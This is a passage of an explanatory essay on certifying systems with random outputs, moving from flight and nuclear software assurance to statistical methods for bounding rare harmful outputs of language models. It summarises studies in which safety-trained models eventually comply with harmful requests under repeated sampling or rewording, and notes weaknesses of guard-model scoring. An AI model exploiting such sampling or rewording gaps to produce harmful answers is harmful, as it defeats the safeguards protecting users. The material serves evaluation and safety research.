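Since testing could not supply the numbers, engineers looked for other evidence, such as how quickly a program's failure probability fell as its bugs were fixed. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which this probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes. But the last of those bugs would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

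Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing a fault can introduce a new one, so Littlewood recommends treating a safety-critical program as new after every fix and counting only the failure-free running since then. The case for this is stronger with a language model, because retraining it to correct one kind of answer changes weights that also affect many other kinds.

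Another idea was to have several teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together about three times in 10<sup>12</sup>. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. They failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and an input that is hard for one version is often hard for the others.

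A vote among ten answers from one language model has the same weakness, because all ten come from the same weights. If the model gives the wrong answer about a forgery most of the time, the majority will usually be wrong too.

A good development process is evidence too, but Littlewood and Strigini show that it supports only modest claims. Suppose a method has produced $n$ products, all of which turned out to be reliable enough, and nothing else is known about it. The probability that the next product will also be reliable enough is then

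$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After ten successes out of ten, this probability is 11/12, so the next product has about an 8% chance of falling short. Few methods have even that record, because finding out whether a product is ultra-reliable takes years of use.

Proof can cover every input, which no test can do. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no real application simple enough for a proof to give practically complete assurance. Proof tools have improved greatly since then, as Qin and colleagues' proof for the Vosti server software shows. But a proof only shows that the program matches a formal description of what it should do. Even a correct proof gives no protection if that description is wrong, and a proof is impossible without a formal description, which nobody has for a forged invoice.

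### What certifiers did instead

Aviation's software standard sets no numerical requirement for the probability of software errors. DO-178B, the earlier version, explained that none of the methods considered for estimating that probability gave enough confidence, and DO-178C takes the same approach. A level A certificate means that the developer has met the objectives for level A, and implies no particular failure rate.

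Littlewood and Strigini thought the guidelines on good practice provided far less assurance than aircraft need, and that regulators who treat other risks quantitatively should not exempt software. Seven years later, Littlewood still saw no evidence that good practice was sufficient, but acknowledged that the service record of recent airliners had borne out the claims made for them. The loss of an Ariane 5 rocket showed that equally competent engineers could fail.

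That record counts in favour of aviation's approach, but it comes from software that programmers wrote to detailed requirements. It therefore offers little reason to trust a language model whose developer also kept careful records and held reviews.

At Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, a program of about 100,000 lines detects dangerous conditions and shuts down the reactor. Nuclear regulators originally required its designers to show that it would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, the lowest failure rate that British guidelines allowed anyone to assume for safety-critical software. Assessors had evidence about how the program was written, extensive test results, and the largest automated code analysis of its kind attempted up to then. But some of the most complex code could not be analyzed, and the tests did not represent real demands closely enough to estimate a failure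 rate.

According to Littlewood, the experts agreed that this evidence could not support 1 in 10,000 but could support 1 in 1,000. After re-examining the safety case for the whole plant, they found the weaker figure was good enough. The plant also had a much simpler, hard-wired backup. A statistical test of about 46,000 demands came only after the system was licensed. Even here, the licence rested on expert judgement and on the plant's ability to tolerate less reliable software than its designers had first wanted.

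### The argument against certifying random outputs

The case against certifying a system with random outputs can seem to need only one step. If the same request can succeed today and fail tomorrow, no test can settle anything. But certifiers never relied on tests alone, so the argument also has to rule out their other evidence. That takes four premises, and only one of them is about randomness:

| Premise | What it concerns | Does it hold for flight software? | Does it hold for a language model made deterministic? |
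|---|---|---|---|
| The same input can produce different outputs, so the system may later fail a test it has passed | Randomness | No | No |
| Nobody can run enough tests to show directly that failures are rare enough | The amount of testing | Yes | Yes, if the target is strict |
| Nobody has written requirements that settle the right output for every input | Missing specifications | Mostly not | Yes |
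| Nobody can confirm by reading the system's internals that it meets its requirements | Unreadable weights | Mostly not | Yes |

If all four premises hold, little evidence is left to support a certificate. Nobody can test flight software enough either, but its developers can also use requirements and readable code as evidence. Making a language model deterministic removes only the premise about randomness, and its developers still have neither requirements nor readable code to rely on.

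The premise about randomness is true of ordinary language models, but it adds less to the difficulty than it seems to. Let $\Pr(x)$ be the probability that the next input is $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the system gets $x$ wrong. The probability of failure on the next input is

$$p = \sum_x \Pr(x)\,q(x)$$

For deterministic software, $q(x)$ is always 0 or 1, but for a model that samples its answers it can be anything in between. One assistant might always pay the same one of 63 suspicious invoices and always hold the other 62, while another has a 1 in 63 chance of paying each one. If all the invoices are equally likely to arrive, $p$ is the same for both assistants, and so is the test time in Butler and Finelli's formula.

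Randomness makes individual tests less informative, because one sampled answer leaves $q(x)$ uncertain and the tester has to repeat the test to estimate it. But the payment assistant will rarely receive a tested invoice again, so most of the uncertainty is about untested invoices.

Some programs with random outputs have much stronger guarantees than flight software. Cryptographic software needs very large prime numbers and often checks candidates with the Miller–Rabin test. Each round of the test picks a random number and uses it in a calculation. A prime passes every round, while an odd non-prime passes a given round with a probability of at most one in four. Twenty independent rounds therefore accept a non-prime with a probability of at most 1 in 4<sup>20</sup>, less than one in a trillion. The US federal standard for digital signatures permits tests of this kind.

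Mathematicians proved the bound on that probability rather than measuring it. They could do this because "prime" has an exact definition and the procedure is simple enough to reason about. Random outputs therefore don't prevent assurance or official approval when there is a precise specification and a method that people can analyse.

Missing specifications are a more serious obstacle. A company can write requirements for its payment assistant, such as "hold any invoice that is probably forged". But nobody can break that down into low-level requirements from which a programmer could write code, and companies use language models mostly for tasks like this. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warned that the behaviour of systems that learn from data may be hard to describe fully through the step-by-step breakdown of requirements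 used in conventional development.

Some of the system's requirements are exact, however, such as the rule that money goes only to approved accounts. The missing specification is therefore an argument against certifying the model's judgement, but not against certifying that the system meets these exact requirements.

A model's weights are unreadable, which prevents the kind of review that compensates for limited testing. A reviewer can read the gate's single line of code and see that it compares the amount with £5,000, but nobody can read a model's weights and find the rule by which it recognises a changed bank account. Conventional code can also be hard to analyse. Parts of Sizewell B's code defied analysis, and Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped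 working properly.

A better method for inspecting weights would weaken this premise even if the outputs stayed just as random, and serving the model deterministically wouldn't make its weights easier to read. A company that wants to know why it can't certify its assistant's judgement should look first at the vague requirements and the opaque weights.

### How aviation regulators treat machine learning

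European regulators describe much the same problem. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA stated that existing assurance methods are not adapted to machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data. The paper lists nine main challenges, including unrepresentative data, unintended behaviour, and models that people cannot understand. One refers broadly to "uncertainties" and another to the models' "stochastic origin", but none mentions outputs that vary from run to run.

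EASA's answer, which it calls learning assurance, moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training process. A developer must show that the data are correct, complete and representative, that the model performs well enough on data it was not trained on, and that it remains reliable in all foreseeable conditions. EASA also accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "black box", in which case they must address the remaining risk in another way.

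EASA also set strict limits on where it would initially accept machine learning. A model that learns from examples labelled with the right answer may not be part of any component at the two highest assurance levels (A and B for aircraft), where a failure would do the most harm. Models that learn from unlabelled data are allowed only at level D. EASA promised to revisit these limits once it had more experience.

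EASA also classifies systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1 the system assists a person, who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2 it can act under a person's full oversight. At Level 3 it has full authority, with remote monitoring at most. By analogy, a payment assistant that drafts recommendations for a clerk would be at Level 1, while one that sends small payments without human involvement would be at Level 3. The 2024 paper covers only Levels 1 and 2, and leaves large language models for later editions.

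On 10 November 2025 EASA proposed formal rules, NPA 2025-07, which set out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU's AI Act, the general law that imposes requirements on high-risk AI systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the proposal covers models that learn from labelled or unlabelled data, at Levels 1 and 2. EASA left generative AI, which includes language models, to a future extension.

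A second proposal, due in 2026, is meant to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, on subjects from aircraft design to air traffic control and ground handling. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal by 10 September.

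In June 2026 EASA released a draft third edition of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 systems and models that learn by trial and error. EASA has dealt with language models mainly in its research. For a 2025 event, it scheduled a presentation of a joint study with the Lufthansa Group on a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out its approach in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The roadmap is a plan of work and sets no criteria for approving a language model. The FAA favours starting with low-risk uses, gaining experience gradually, and relying on industry standards where possible. A joint American and European committee has been drafting one such standard for machine learning in aviation, and EASA is following its work.

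The FAA's roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, which finishes training before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. Randomness does not affect this classification, so a language model with fixed weights counts as learned AI even if it samples every answer. A deterministic program that kept updating its weights would count as learning AI, and evidence from before its approval would gradually cease to apply.

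## What repeated testing can show about rare harmful outputs

For any one request, a language model with fixed weights behaves like a biased coin. As long as nobody changes the request, the settings or the software, every newly sampled answer has the same probability of being harmful. Call this probability $p$:

$$p = \sum_y \Pr(y \mid x)\,h(y)$$

Here $x$ is the request, the sum runs over all possible answers $y$, and $h(y)$ is 1 if a judge counts the answer as harmful and 0 if not. The judge can be a person, a list of forbidden words or another language model. Nobody can compute this sum directly, but a tester can sample the model many times and count the harmful answers.

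Suppose the auditor gives the payment assistant the same suspicious invoice 3,000 times, with a fresh seed each time, and it never pays.

### What a run of clean answers proves

If the assistant pays with probability $p$, the chance that it gets through $n$ samples without paying is $(1-p)^n$. In the earlier example $p$ was 1 in 63, and a hundred samples would all come out clean about 20% of the time. A clean record can therefore hide a real risk, but it does count against large values of $p$. By convention, testers rule out any value that would have made the clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives, $U$, satisfies

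$$(1-U)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-U) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $U$ is small, $\ln(1-U)$ is close to $-U$, so $U$ is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean samples, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about 1 in 1,000.

| Clean samples | Rule of three | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
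| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.299% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.02995% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 0.9986 in a million |

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that zero observed events do not mean zero risk. But *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Similarly, a hundred clean samples give a limit of about 3% on the model's failure rate, but the actual rate may be lower.

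The exact limits come from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, which also works when some of the answers are harmful. If $k$ of the $n$ answers are harmful, the upper limit solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

With $k=0$ this reduces to the formula above. A single harmful answer raises the upper limit from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so a tester who sees one failure needs 4.7 million samples instead of 3 million to put $p$ below one in a million. The method can also give a lower limit. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, it puts $p$ between 4.8 and 18 in 10,000, with a 2.5% allowance for error on each side.

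*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the method to false alarms in software that detects AI-written text, calculates that showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes at least 2,995 clean documents. The 95% means that if many auditors ran tests of the same fixed size, at least 95% of them would get a limit no lower than the true rate. As the paper also points out, the limit gives no probability for the rate itself, though the 95% is easy to misread as one.

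The auditor also has to fix the number of samples in advance. A model with a $p$ of 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of producing no harmful outputs in 3,000 samples. But if its developer can repeat the test up to twenty times and report the first clean batch, the chance of passing rises to about 64%. The samples must also be independent. On a deterministic server, 3 million runs with the same seed all return the same answer, so they count as only one sample.

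### When one in a million is too often

Suppose a model's chance of a harmful answer is one in a million per request, and it receives a million requests a day. On average it gives one harmful answer a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-1} \approx 63\%$$

Over a week, the chance of at least one failure is 99.9%. The same arithmetic holds for different requests if their average failure rate is one in a million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

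If a company wants at most a 5% chance of any harmful answer over the $N$ times customers will ever use its model, the probability $p$ of a harmful answer on each use has to be below about $0.051/N$. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about $58N$ test samples with no harmful answers. The need for so much testing is also what makes ultra-reliable flight software untestable.

Testing is more useful when the harm is less rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses about a model, that its harm rate is $p_u$ or that it is half as high. A clean record multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

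$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_u/2}\right)^n$$

Kaur's example has 520 tests, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If the higher rate, $p_u$, is 1 in 100, finding no harmful answers cuts the odds of that rate to about a fourteenth of what they were. If $p_u$ is 1 in 1,000, someone who began with even odds would still give the higher rate a 44% chance after finding none. A single harmful answer would have raised that chance from 50% to 61%.

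If the worse of two hypotheses puts the rate of harmful answers below about 1.3 in 1,000, one harmful answer in 520 tests is stronger evidence than none. Above that rate, seeing none is stronger evidence than seeing one, and Kaur uses this to argue that safety benchmarks are more informative than their critics allow. The comparison is a little odd at high rates. By Kaur's formula, when the worse hypothesis predicts about five harmful answers, seeing only one also favours the safer hypothesis.

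Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the practical limit for testing. Even if none of them produces a harmful output, the test cannot halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

One alternative is a more demanding test, such as having a team attack the model. If the team would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed attack gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers in the 1-in-1,000 case. These success rates are illustrative. To use this argument, a tester would need to know how often the attack works on models that are in fact safe, because the failure of an attack that nearly always works on both kinds of model is almost no evidence of safety.

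### Harmful answers that appear after thousands of tries

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this kind of repeated testing on a large scale in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They took 313 openly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, such as one for help with a deceptive email to obtain banking details, and used no tricks to get round the models' safety training. They put each request to five fairly small models trained to refuse such requests, first taking one greedy answer and then sampling 10,000 answers at temperature 1. A separate model graded each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

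| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A tester who took one greedy answer per request would have found four of these models nearly perfect. The second column measures how many refusals would eventually fail if someone kept asking, not how often the models gave harmful answers, since one harmful answer in 10,000 is enough for a request to count. The number of samples also affects which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

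For the requests that stayed clean, 10,000 samples show only that $p$ is below 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the one-in-a-million level. All 15.65 million answers in the experiment would have been enough to show $p$ below one in a million for only five requests.

Mistakes by the grading model matter more as the number of samples grows. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one answer flagged as harmful, even if the model had never given one. The Olmo result suggests that the error rate was lower, at least for that model's refusals. If the errors were spread evenly over the requests, a rate of just 2 in 100,000 would account for all of Olmo's 17.9%. Other models may write refusals that are harder to grade, so some of the increase in the table could come from grading errors. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that grading models make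 mistakes.

### Refusals that change from run to run

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, took far fewer samples of more requests. The study put 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five seeds at each. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once across the 20 runs for 18% to 28% of requests. The table gives the share of requests whose label changed between seeds while the temperature stayed the same:

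| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Some of these changes are less alarming than they sound, because an answer can move from a refusal to a hedged reply without doing harm. When Larsen merged the middle label with one of the other two, the average share of requests with a change fell from 24.9% to either 17.8% or 11.4%, depending on which label it was merged with. The least stable requests mostly concerned copyrighted text, where it is less clear what a model should refuse. Nearly nine in ten requests about copyrighted text were unstable by Larsen's measure, while none of the 15 about self-harm were.

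The changes at temperature zero cannot come from sampling. Larsen ran the models without batch-invariant kernels, and Qwen 2.5 gave the same text under all five seeds for only 17.6% of requests. The judge also gave different labels to identical answers in nine of the 154 cases where Qwen 2.5's five answers matched exactly. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1, so some of the measured variation came from the judge rather than the model being tested.

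Larsen also calculated how many samples a tester needs. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, a single answer matched the majority label from five seeds 90.3% of the time, and the majority of three answers matched it 94.8% of the time. From results pooled across all temperatures, Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, and ten or more before deciding whether to deploy the model.

Those numbers are reasonable for finding out what a model usually does, but far too small for detecting rare harm. If a model complies once in 20 tries, its majority label is still "refuse", and a test that reports "refuse" counts as correct. By the exact formula, three clean answers show only that $p$ is below 63%, and ten show only that it is below 26%.

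Larsen's figures show that some refusals are weak. Among the 454 model-request pairs that produced at least one full compliance within 20 runs, the median number of tries needed to get one was two. This median excludes pairs that never fully complied in those runs, so it describes the weakest refusals rather than typical ones.

### Estimating a rare probability with fewer samples

Nearly all the effort in direct sampling is wasted on harmless answers. Liu and colleagues estimate that reliably measuring a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about a million samples. Importance sampling is an older statistical method for reducing this number. The tester draws answers from a second model, called the proposal, that gives harmful answers more often, and then corrects the estimate for the difference between the two models.

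Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model under test gives answer $y$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the probability that the proposal gives it. The tester draws $k$ answers from the proposal and computes

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{Q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

The fraction corrects for the difference between how often the proposal and the model under test give an answer. If the proposal gives an answer a thousand times as often as the model does, each appearance counts as a thousandth of an appearance.

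Suppose the payment assistant pays a certain invoice with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a proposal model pays it half the time. A thousand direct samples would contain no payment about 90% of the time. A thousand samples from the proposal model would contain about 500 payments, each with a weight of 0.0001 divided by 0.5, or 0.0002. The weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, the assistant's true probability of paying.

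The estimate is correct on average for any proposal that can give every answer the model under test can give, but a single estimate may be far off. If the assistant sometimes pays after writing a kind of text that the proposal hardly ever writes, most runs will miss those payments and give estimates that are too low. A good proposal gives harmful answers often but otherwise stays close to the model under test.

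Angell and colleagues built proposals from altered versions of each model and used a tenth of the requests to choose among them. Their estimates generally agreed with direct sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and they could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked on two milder faults, flattery and made-up facts, in tests on two of the models.

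However, Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples and left out requests for which direct sampling had found no harmful outputs. Some of their estimates, including one of 5 in 10<sup>12</sup>, are far too small to check this way. Those may be right, but the agreement at 1 in 1,000 does little to support them. The method also needs the exact probability of each answer under both models, so a customer who can only send requests to a provider's model cannot use it.

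Liu and colleagues use weighted ensemble sampling, which does not need a proposal. The original model writes many answers in parallel, and the method pauses them at intervals. It groups the unfinished answers by signals from inside the model that help to predict how they will end. It then copies answers in the small groups, drops some from the large ones, and adjusts their weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

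Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look as if they may turn harmful. Together they carry 1% of the weight. The method replaces them with 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.002%, and the model continues each copy separately. If 50 of the copies and none of the other 990 answers end up harmful, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.1%.

Poor grouping makes this estimate noisier but does not bias it. The answers also come from the original model, so a tester who later changes the definition of harm can reuse them. With importance sampling, a proposal designed for one kind of harm may produce too few examples of another. Neither method gives an upper limit that is certain to hold, and with a modest number of samples, neither gives one with a stated confidence. Both are therefore more useful for finding weak spots and comparing models than for certifying that a probability is below a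 threshold.

### Lower bounds can convict a model but not clear it

Some methods search through the possible answers instead of sampling them. A model's answers form a tree that branches at every token, and each path through it is one answer. Nazeri and colleagues explore part of this tree, guided by a score that favours branches likely to turn harmful. Whenever the text so far is already harmful, they add its probability to a running total and stop exploring that branch, since nothing written afterwards can undo the harm. If $S$ is the set of harmful branches found so far, then

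$$\sum_{y \in S}\Pr(y \mid x) \;\le\; p$$

The total can never exceed $p$, because it leaves out only harmful answers that the search has not found. This bound holds with certainty, not just 95% confidence. If the score that guides the search is poor, the search is slower but the bound still holds.

In one test, Nazeri and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1 with a budget of 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, and the Clopper-Pearson method put $p$, the probability of a harmful answer, between zero and 5.2%. Using their search, they proved that $p$ was at least 4 in 10 million. When they asked the same model how to rob a bank, at temperature 0.4, they proved a lower bound of 1.3 in a million.

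If a company's standard is one harmful answer in a million, the bank-robbery result shows that the model fails it for that request, and further testing could not reverse the finding. The other result doesn't show whether the model meets the standard. The true probability could be 4 in 10 million, which would meet it, or several per cent, which would be tens of thousands of times too high. A low bound may mean that the model is safe or that the search stopped too early.

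Many of the bounds, like those for Phi-4, are too small to matter in themselves. Even if every request to ChatGPT were the one put to Phi-4, an event with a probability equal to the highest of those bounds would happen only about once in 36 years. Developers may still find the examples useful for training the model not to give those answers. In three of the experiments, though, answers were judged only against a short list of forbidden words, so any answer containing one counted as harmful.

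To clear a model, a tester also has to account for the answers that the search has not examined. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, do this by always exploring the most probable unfinished answer next and keeping track of all the probability that remains. Their upper bound on harm treats every unexplored answer as harmful:

$$p_{\text{harmful found}} \;\le\; p \;\le\; p_{\text{harmful found}} + p_{\text{unexplored}}$$

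In the toy example, the payment assistant starts its answer with "hold" 86.7% of the time, "ask" 11.7% and "pay" 1.6%. Suppose a search has confirmed that everything after "hold" is harmless and everything after "pay" is harmful, but has not covered what follows "ask". Then $p$ is between 1.6% and 13.3%. Nazeri and colleagues' method would give only the lower bound, 1.6%.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models on 300 prompts designed to produce toxic text. They called a prompt risky if more than 10% of the model's possible answers, weighted by probability, were toxic, and safe otherwise. For Qwen3-4B they proved 54 prompts risky and 142 safe, and left 104 undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes. When they ran their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method with the same budget, they proved fewer prompts risky and none safe.

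A 10% threshold is very lenient, and the answers were at most 32 tokens long. For Qwen3-4B, unexplored answers still accounted for 22% of the probability on average when the search ended. To prove that $p$ is below one in a million, the search would have to reduce that share to below one in a million, and the number of branches to examine grows quickly with answer length. So the method can show that a model's short answers meet a lenient threshold, but it is far from showing that full-length answers meet a strict one.

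### From one prompt to many

Even a perfect measurement of $p$ covers only one wording of one request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, and estimated the probability that each rewording would get a harmful answer. Rewording often changed this probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in a million, but it was 19% for the rewording most likely to get one.

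Picking the worst of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the effect of rewording, so Angell and colleagues checked it by direct sampling. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The effect is therefore real, and it can easily outweigh the difference between drawing 1,000 samples and drawing 10,000.

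They then used their estimates to forecast the worst case among new requests. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of tested requests whose $p$ is at most $\tau$. If $n$ new requests come independently from the same source, the chance that at least one has a $p$ above $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If 1% of tested requests have a $p$ above 10%, for example, there is a 63% chance that the next hundred will include at least one such request. Angell and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on their 7,725 rewordings, using 30% to predict the rest, and the forecasts were accurate. The test was fairly easy because a random split puts different wordings of the same request in both sets.

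Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, also work with many prompts, and they do give an upper limit. Their system places a second model, a guard, beside the language model. The guard checks the answer claim by claim as the model writes it, and the system goes back and rewrites any claim that the guard considers unsafe. To certify the combined system, they run it on $N$ test prompts, have a guard score the risk of each answer from 0 to 1, and take the average score, $\hat R$. For a chance of error $\delta$, the upper limit $U$ is the value above $\hat R$ that solves

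$$\hat R\,\ln\frac{\hat R}{U} + (1-\hat R)\ln\frac{1-\hat R}{1-U} = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

A second limit comes from the binomial distribution, and the lower of the two is used. An average score of 2% on 1,000 prompts gives a limit of a little over 3% with 95% confidence. If every answer scores zero, the left side becomes $-\ln(1-U)$, and $U$ is $1-\delta^{1/N}$. This is the rule of three again, so the more complex method does not reduce the number of tests needed to rule out rare harm.

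The method can also certify several settings, such as different levels of strictness for the guard. The tester must then divide the allowed error among them, because one of many settings may look good by luck. With 20 settings and an equal share for each, the limit for a perfect score rises from about $3/N$ to about $6/N$. Every setting that Kang and colleagues had certified for an average risk of at most 10% stayed below that level in tests on requests with added text designed to bypass the safety training.

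The wording of their theorem suggests a limit on the risk of each answer, but the proof limits only the average over prompts. If the average risk is 1 in 1,000, the system could still fail every time on one prompt in 1,000. The limit would not protect the payment company from a forger who found such a prompt.

The limit also depends on the guard, because the method measures the guard's score. By default, Kang and colleagues use the same guard to filter the answers and to score them afterwards. A harmful answer that the guard wrongly rates as safe therefore gets through the filter and also counts as safe in the test. An independent judge would reduce this problem, though two models may well miss the same harmful answers.

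Finally, the test prompts must be a fair sample of the requests the system will receive. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of question or attack can invalidate the limit once the system is in service.

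## Why a measured failure rate may not hold in use

An auditor tries the payment assistant on 3,000 different suspicious invoices, and it holds every one. By the rule of three, it wrongly pays fewer than 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. That limit also applies to next year's invoices if five assumptions hold:

- Next year's suspicious invoices come from the same mix as the test invoices.
- The trials are independent, so each one adds new information.
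- Whoever or whatever marks the decisions can recognise a wrong one.
- The model and its settings stay the same.
- The assistant behaves the same way under test as it does at work.

The 3,000 clean results cannot confirm any of these, and a larger test with the same flaw would give a more precise estimate that is still wrong.

### Inputs that the tests did not cover

Suppose the assistant wrongly pays 1 in 10,000 suspicious invoices that come without a forged note from the finance director, and half of those that come with one. If one test invoice in 10,000 has such a note, the overall failure rate is about 1.5 in 10,000, and there is a 64% chance that 3,000 tests will show no failures. If forgers then learn that the note works and add it to one suspicious invoice in ten, the failure rate rises to 5%, although the model has not changed.

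Estimating how often rare inputs cause trouble is hard even for someone who knows the mix of inputs exactly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this simpler problem because rare inputs can become common when circumstances change, especially if an attacker chooses them. They ran three very small language models with greedy decoding, so all the randomness was in the inputs. These came from eight artificial sources, such as random strings of English words. For an input $x$ from source $D$, they wanted the probability that the model $M$ would produce a particular token $t$ next:

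$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x) = t]$$

They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to measure token probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

One approach is importance sampling, applied to the inputs instead of the answers. The other, activation extrapolation, does not need to find an input that produces the token. Its main version takes the numbers that the model computes just before it scores the tokens and splits them into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two parts were independent, which turns 65,536 real runs into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of synthetic runs in which the token would score highest.

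Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling tended to do better than extrapolation. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling is likely to fail when nobody can find an input that causes the harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) develops a related method that searches the model's internal states rather than texts. This method is meant for diagnosis, since finding one failure does not show how common failures are. Wu and Hilton's methods need an exact description of the input source, and nobody has one for the invoices that outsiders will send.

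Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a sample of prompts instead. They ask what a small test reveals about a much larger number of prompts from the same source. Much of the risk often comes from the few worst prompts, so they estimate each test prompt's probability $p$ of producing harm and look at how the highest values grow with the number of prompts. Their forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records. They convert each probability into a score:

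$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Let $\psi_n$ be the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, the theory suggests a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} \approx a\,\psi_n + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger $n$. In practice this means that if the worst probability is 1 in 10<sup>k</sup>, the exponent $k$ shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. In the example below it shrinks by a third each time:

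| Number of prompts | Probability of harm for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) |

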